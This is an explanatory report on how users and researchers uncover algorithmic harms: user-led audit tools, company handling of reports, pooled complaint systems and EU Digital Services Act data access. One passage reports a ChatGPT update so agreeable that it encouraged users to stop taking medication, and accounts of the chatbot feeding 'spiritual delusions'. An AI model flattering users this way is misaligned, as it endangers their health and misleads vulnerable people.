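| LinkedIn reach | Women who had lost readers | Users, and LinkedIn on some of their examples | Nothing definite about gender | LinkedIn denied using gender, and users petitioned for an audit |
| Instacart prices | Campaign groups and journalists | Volunteers, 193 of whose carts were usable | Different prices for the same item at the same time | Instacart stopped retailers' price tests |

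As the Twitter and Apple Card cases show, a company's decision to change something doesn't confirm what users believed.

The clearest answers came from comparisons that anyone could repeat or from people who had the full records. Booking.com's guests needed only arithmetic to make their comparison, the regulator had the bank's files, and the drivers had their own records. The women on LinkedIn had neither a comparison that anyone could repeat nor the full records.

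In 2020, an algorithm set pupils' grades in England for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. After protests, as DeVrio and colleagues note, the authorities withdrew these grades and used teachers' assessments instead. The pupils got this result unusually fast. Thousands of them had received bad news on the same day, they knew what their teachers had expected of them, and the government could reverse the decision.

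### Why discoveries stall

Many discoveries stay private because the person who makes them finds a way round the problem. The person who searched for "lesbian wedding", for example, got better pictures without telling Google about the problem. DeVrio and colleagues sorted 169 responses to algorithmic harm into nine types, from changing a search term to going to court. They found three strategies behind these responses, which were protecting oneself, putting pressure on whoever controls the system, and strengthening one's position by sharing information and organising. Protecting oneself tends to help soonest, but it leaves the system unchanged.

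Complaints that become public compete for attention. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two problems with ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot so agreeable that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples, many of them funny, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have fed "spiritual delusions". These accounts reached national magazines, but OpenAI had published no specific response when Dai and colleagues wrote the paper.

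They acknowledge that the delusions were harder to deal with, because many had developed over weeks and no single update was to blame. But they suspect that how people learned of the two problems also made a difference. Likes and reposts on Twitter roughly showed how many users had encountered the first problem, while Reddit threads and magazine features presented the delusions as individual stories, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions.

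A serious fault can stay hidden simply because few users run into it. Suppose an app has 50 million users, and 1% of those affected by a fault post about it. A fault that affects everyone would lead to 500,000 posts, while one that affects 1 user in 10,000 would lead to 50. Spread over a year, that is about one post a week, and the people who write them may never find one another.

Official complaint systems can also handle cases separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond to the customer. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from looking at the complaints together, although academics who did so found troubling patterns.

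### Tools for user-led audits

Researchers have tried to make discovery depend less on luck. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a web tool that lets ordinary people check Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity. Publishers use Perspective's scores to hold comments for review or reject them.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a user can audit Perspective's toxicity scores. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It needs so few ratings because it combines them with those other people gave when labelling Perspective's training data. The user then picks a topic, reviews comments where Perspective's scores differ from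 the predictions, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. For instance, Perspective missed veiled hate and marked as toxic some slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. A single toxicity score can't satisfy both groups, so the developer has to choose between them.

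With IndieLabel, a user can back up a complaint with many examples instead of one. But the tool compares Perspective's scores with its guess at the user's opinion, so users still have to read the comments before reporting them. It also needs a large set of comments that other people have already rated, and an outsider auditing a company's feed would first have to obtain similar data.

Users' reports don't necessarily reach anyone who can act on them. In the public version of IndieLabel that Lam, Pan and colleagues describe in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, the reports go to a vulnerability database run by an outside organisation. Lam told Stanford HAI that users have to rely on public pressure if a developer refuses to act.

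In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students at an American university test a tool for finding bias in image generators. The tool shows the results of two prompts side by side and provides worked examples and other users' reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the much better-quality pictures for "Indian people". The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared prompts.

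But the reports covered a narrow range. Of the 205 tags that named an affected group, 37% concerned race and 32% gender. Students who viewed more of the worked examples reported problems more often, though many of their reports were close variations on those examples. The researchers had recruited students partly to avoid burdening marginalised people with an unfinished tool, so the group was a poor test of whether WeAudit can draw on marginalised people's experience.

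Unpaid participation also declined. The students could keep using the discussion forum for three weeks after the session, and 17 of the 45 posted there.

The researchers paid 84 people on a crowdwork website to check the reports. On average, about 80% of a report's checkers could see why its author found the result harmful. Most checkers rejected a few reports that everyone on the research team had understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that these came from marginalised students whose groups were under-represented among the checkers. A check meant to remove weak reports can therefore also remove reports of harms that only a minority can recognise.

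Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living found the students' reports useful and could imagine using the tool, but the study did not include a trial of the tool inside a company.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes auditing tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawai'i. Starting with a particular community addresses a recruitment problem, since crowdwork websites may not supply people with the relevant knowledge. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, including those by users, can miss harms that arise from one person's dealings with a personalised system. It also points out that most user audits end in recommendations to developers, which don't help the user while the harm is happening.

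### What companies do with users' reports

A company may not act on even a good report of bias. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies who had asked users to help find bias. They wanted users' help because their own teams had blind spots. One interviewee worked on a language product whose developers didn't speak the language. Several also quoted customers to persuade colleagues whom charts had not convinced.

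All 12 had trouble recruiting the people they needed. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers, which didn't help them reach communities where they knew nobody.

All 12 participants paid their user auditors. Payment is simple when the company sets a task, but five didn't know how payment would work if users led the audit themselves. They would have to decide whether to pay for time, discussion or a promising hypothesis. In most everyday audits, users are unpaid.

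The reports then had to compete with other evidence. Everyone in the study said managers and colleagues wanted clear numbers. One participant could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". Turning reports into numbers can also hide the informed opinions that make them valuable. If 39 of 40 reviewers see nothing wrong with a sentence, and the fortieth belongs to the group it insults, a majority vote overrules the best-informed reviewer.

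Eight participants said that companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One called this "yelling power" and said that their business team would put researchers at a major institute ahead of one person at a community college. Six feared bad publicity. At one company, users had tried to provoke the worst output they could and turned it into a story on social media instead of reporting it. But another company had started working with users only after public pressure, so users have some reason to go public first.

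These 12 people had chosen to involve users and agreed to talk about it. Companies with less interest in the subject may do worse.

Some companies have invited the public to look for bias in their systems. In 2021, Twitter offered rewards for finding bias in its cropping software, and Lam and colleagues report that some of the successful entries came from people without expertise in machine learning. But such programmes last only as long as the company's owner wants them. DeVrio and colleagues note that Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after he took over the company.

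### Adding the reports together

Dai and colleagues propose permanent reporting systems that don't depend on a post going viral. People would report bad experiences with a particular product, an administrator would analyse the reports together, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the product's maker, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency. The maker can fix a problem fastest but can also ignore it. An outsider has less information but can use publicity or the courts.

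Their main example is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One case of heart inflammation after a Covid vaccination proves little, but investigators can look for an unusually high number of reports. Doctors first noticed the inflammation in individual patients. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Investigators could have learned this sooner if they had broken down the figures by age and sex from the start.

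Counts of reports can mislead because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants, 2,000 of them Black, and a charity receives 100 reports of unfair refusals, 40 of them from Black applicants. The reporting rate is then 2% for Black applicants and 0.75% for the rest.

| How much likelier Black applicants are to report the same treatment | Unfair refusals among Black applicants, relative to others |
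|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.7 times as common |
| Twice as likely | 1.3 times as common |
| Three times as likely | 0.9 times as common |

The same 100 reports could come from a bank that treats Black applicants much worse than others or from one that treats them slightly better, depending on reporting rates. Dai and colleagues cite a method for detecting discrimination from such reports, but it requires assuming a limit on how much those rates vary.

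Pooled data has given some users' complaints more force. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla collected reports of videos that people regretted watching on YouTube. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which pools American drivers' ride records, had more effect. According to Dai and colleagues, it helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation.

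### What European law has opened

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure whether or not there has been a scandal. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month. These include LinkedIn, X, TikTok and Booking.com (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were added in August 2026. All of these services must assess the risks their algorithms create, undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers data. They must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

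The DSA also requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms of service, but a list of criteria without weights is of limited use. Users can learn more by comparing the normal feed with the version without profiling, which lets them see what personalisation changes.

Under the DSA, platforms that demote a user's post as a moderation measure must also tell the user and explain why. The European Commission (2025) runs a public database that records platforms' moderation decisions almost in real time. This gives people who suspect a shadowban better evidence than a drop in likes. But users get no notice when ordinary ranking gives their posts little reach.

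The companies' yearly risk assessments are public too. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams recurred in this year's reports, but unequal reach isn't among those four topics.

The reports do contain figures that users could not have collected. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that this figure doesn't show how much AI content on the site remains unlabelled. Auditors also sometimes contradict the companies. Pornhub's auditor rejected the site's reasons for not checking every visitor's age and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

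*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, describes two ways researchers can apply for data. They apply to the platform for public data, such as visible posts. For non-public data, such as how a platform profiles its users or flags their posts, they need approval from a national regulator.

Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications for access to public data, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that LinkedIn's application form didn't specify which tool researchers would use. The only public LinkedIn tool built to meet a legal obligation gave people just their own data, so nobody could use it to compare men's reach with women's.

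The route for requesting non-public data opened on 28 October 2025. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the applications because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025. The European Commission (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. They had approved no applications by mid-September 2026.

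One rejected team describes its experience in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team applied for TikTok data on the first possible day and learned on 19 February that it had failed five of the seven criteria. Careful vetting protects people's private data, but as of September the public had learned nothing from the system about ranking that users hadn't already found out.

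In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. On 16 July 2026, it accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Ireland's regulator can also resume an investigation into X. The company had argued in court that the regulator was exceeding its powers, but it lost in October, The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reports. The court then lifted its stay on the investigation, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

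### Personal records, price labels and published code

People in Britain and the EU can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. British drivers used this right to learn what Uber kept from each fare, though they needed a nonprofit and a team of researchers to turn their separate files into evidence about Uber's pricing. So far, people have learned more about pay through this right than they have about feeds through the access to non-public data that the EU's Digital Services Act provides.

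EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive that requires platforms to tell gig workers about automated systems that affect their pay and conditions, without waiting for each worker to ask. The directive doesn't apply in Britain.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by a retailers' association. Sellers that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price generally have to display this notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

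Shoppers learn from the notice that their own data helped set the price, but not which data the seller used or what other people pay. Sellers don't have to show the notice for purely random price tests, so if Instacart's account of its tests is correct, the price differences that caused so much anger would not have required one.

The code X published includes weights that nobody could have worked out by watching a feed, and outsiders can now see when those weights change. Users who lose readers after an update can therefore check whether a weight change might be the cause, but the code doesn't include the probabilities that the model assigned to their posts.

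### Questions sent to the data

A company can also let outsiders analyse its records without handing them over. LinkedIn did this in the trial described in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*. Four researchers analysed more than 80 million data points across that trial and a similar one at the video site Dailymotion.

The mock data the researchers used to write their analyses was misleading because it was small and tidy, while the real records contained many extreme values. Analyses that had worked on the mock data ran into problems with the real records, and the researchers had to make repeated requests to learn what the real data looked like.

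The main published result was that technology, finance and law accounted for a share of LinkedIn posts two to three times their share of American jobs, while manual work was under-represented. The tool's makers present this as a sign that their method can uncover subtle algorithmic biases. But a simpler explanation is that people in those professions use LinkedIn more than manual workers do. To detect bias in the ranking, the researchers would have to compare how often LinkedIn shows similar posts by different people.

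The trial is still relevant to disputes about reach because it shows that a platform can answer outsiders' questions without exposing its members. It also depended on the companies' consent and on data they supplied.

### Seeing a system and controlling it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question how much disclosure can achieve. They point out that people who can see inside a system may not understand it, and that even those who do may be unable to hold its owner to account.

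People may not understand a system even when they can see its inner workings. A company can publish so much material that the important parts are hard to find, and a learning system may behave in ways that even its builders can't explain. What people see also goes out of date. For example, some of X's weights changed between August and December.

Understanding may not lead to control either. An Uber driver who sees that the company's average cut has risen can't do much about it alone. Ananny and Crawford also warn that disclosure can cause harm, for example by exposing vulnerable people. They recommend studying the people, data, companies and habits that together produce a system's results, as well as looking inside the system. For instance, if LinkedIn's readers prefer posts by men, searching its code for a rule about gender won't reveal that preference.

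Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only feed a system inputs and read its outputs will miss problems. They want auditors to have access to the system's inner workings and to information about how its developers built and tested it.

How much inside access a test needs depends on the system. Outsiders tested Instacart's prices and the Chinese job boards without any, because they could create fair comparisons and see the results on screen. A post's reach on LinkedIn is harder for them to test this way, but the company can score the same post twice, changing only the author's recorded gender.

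LinkedIn could run that test without publishing its code, and the results would answer the women's question about the gender setting better than the code could. But Ananny and Crawford's point about power still applies, because users can only ask LinkedIn to run the test.
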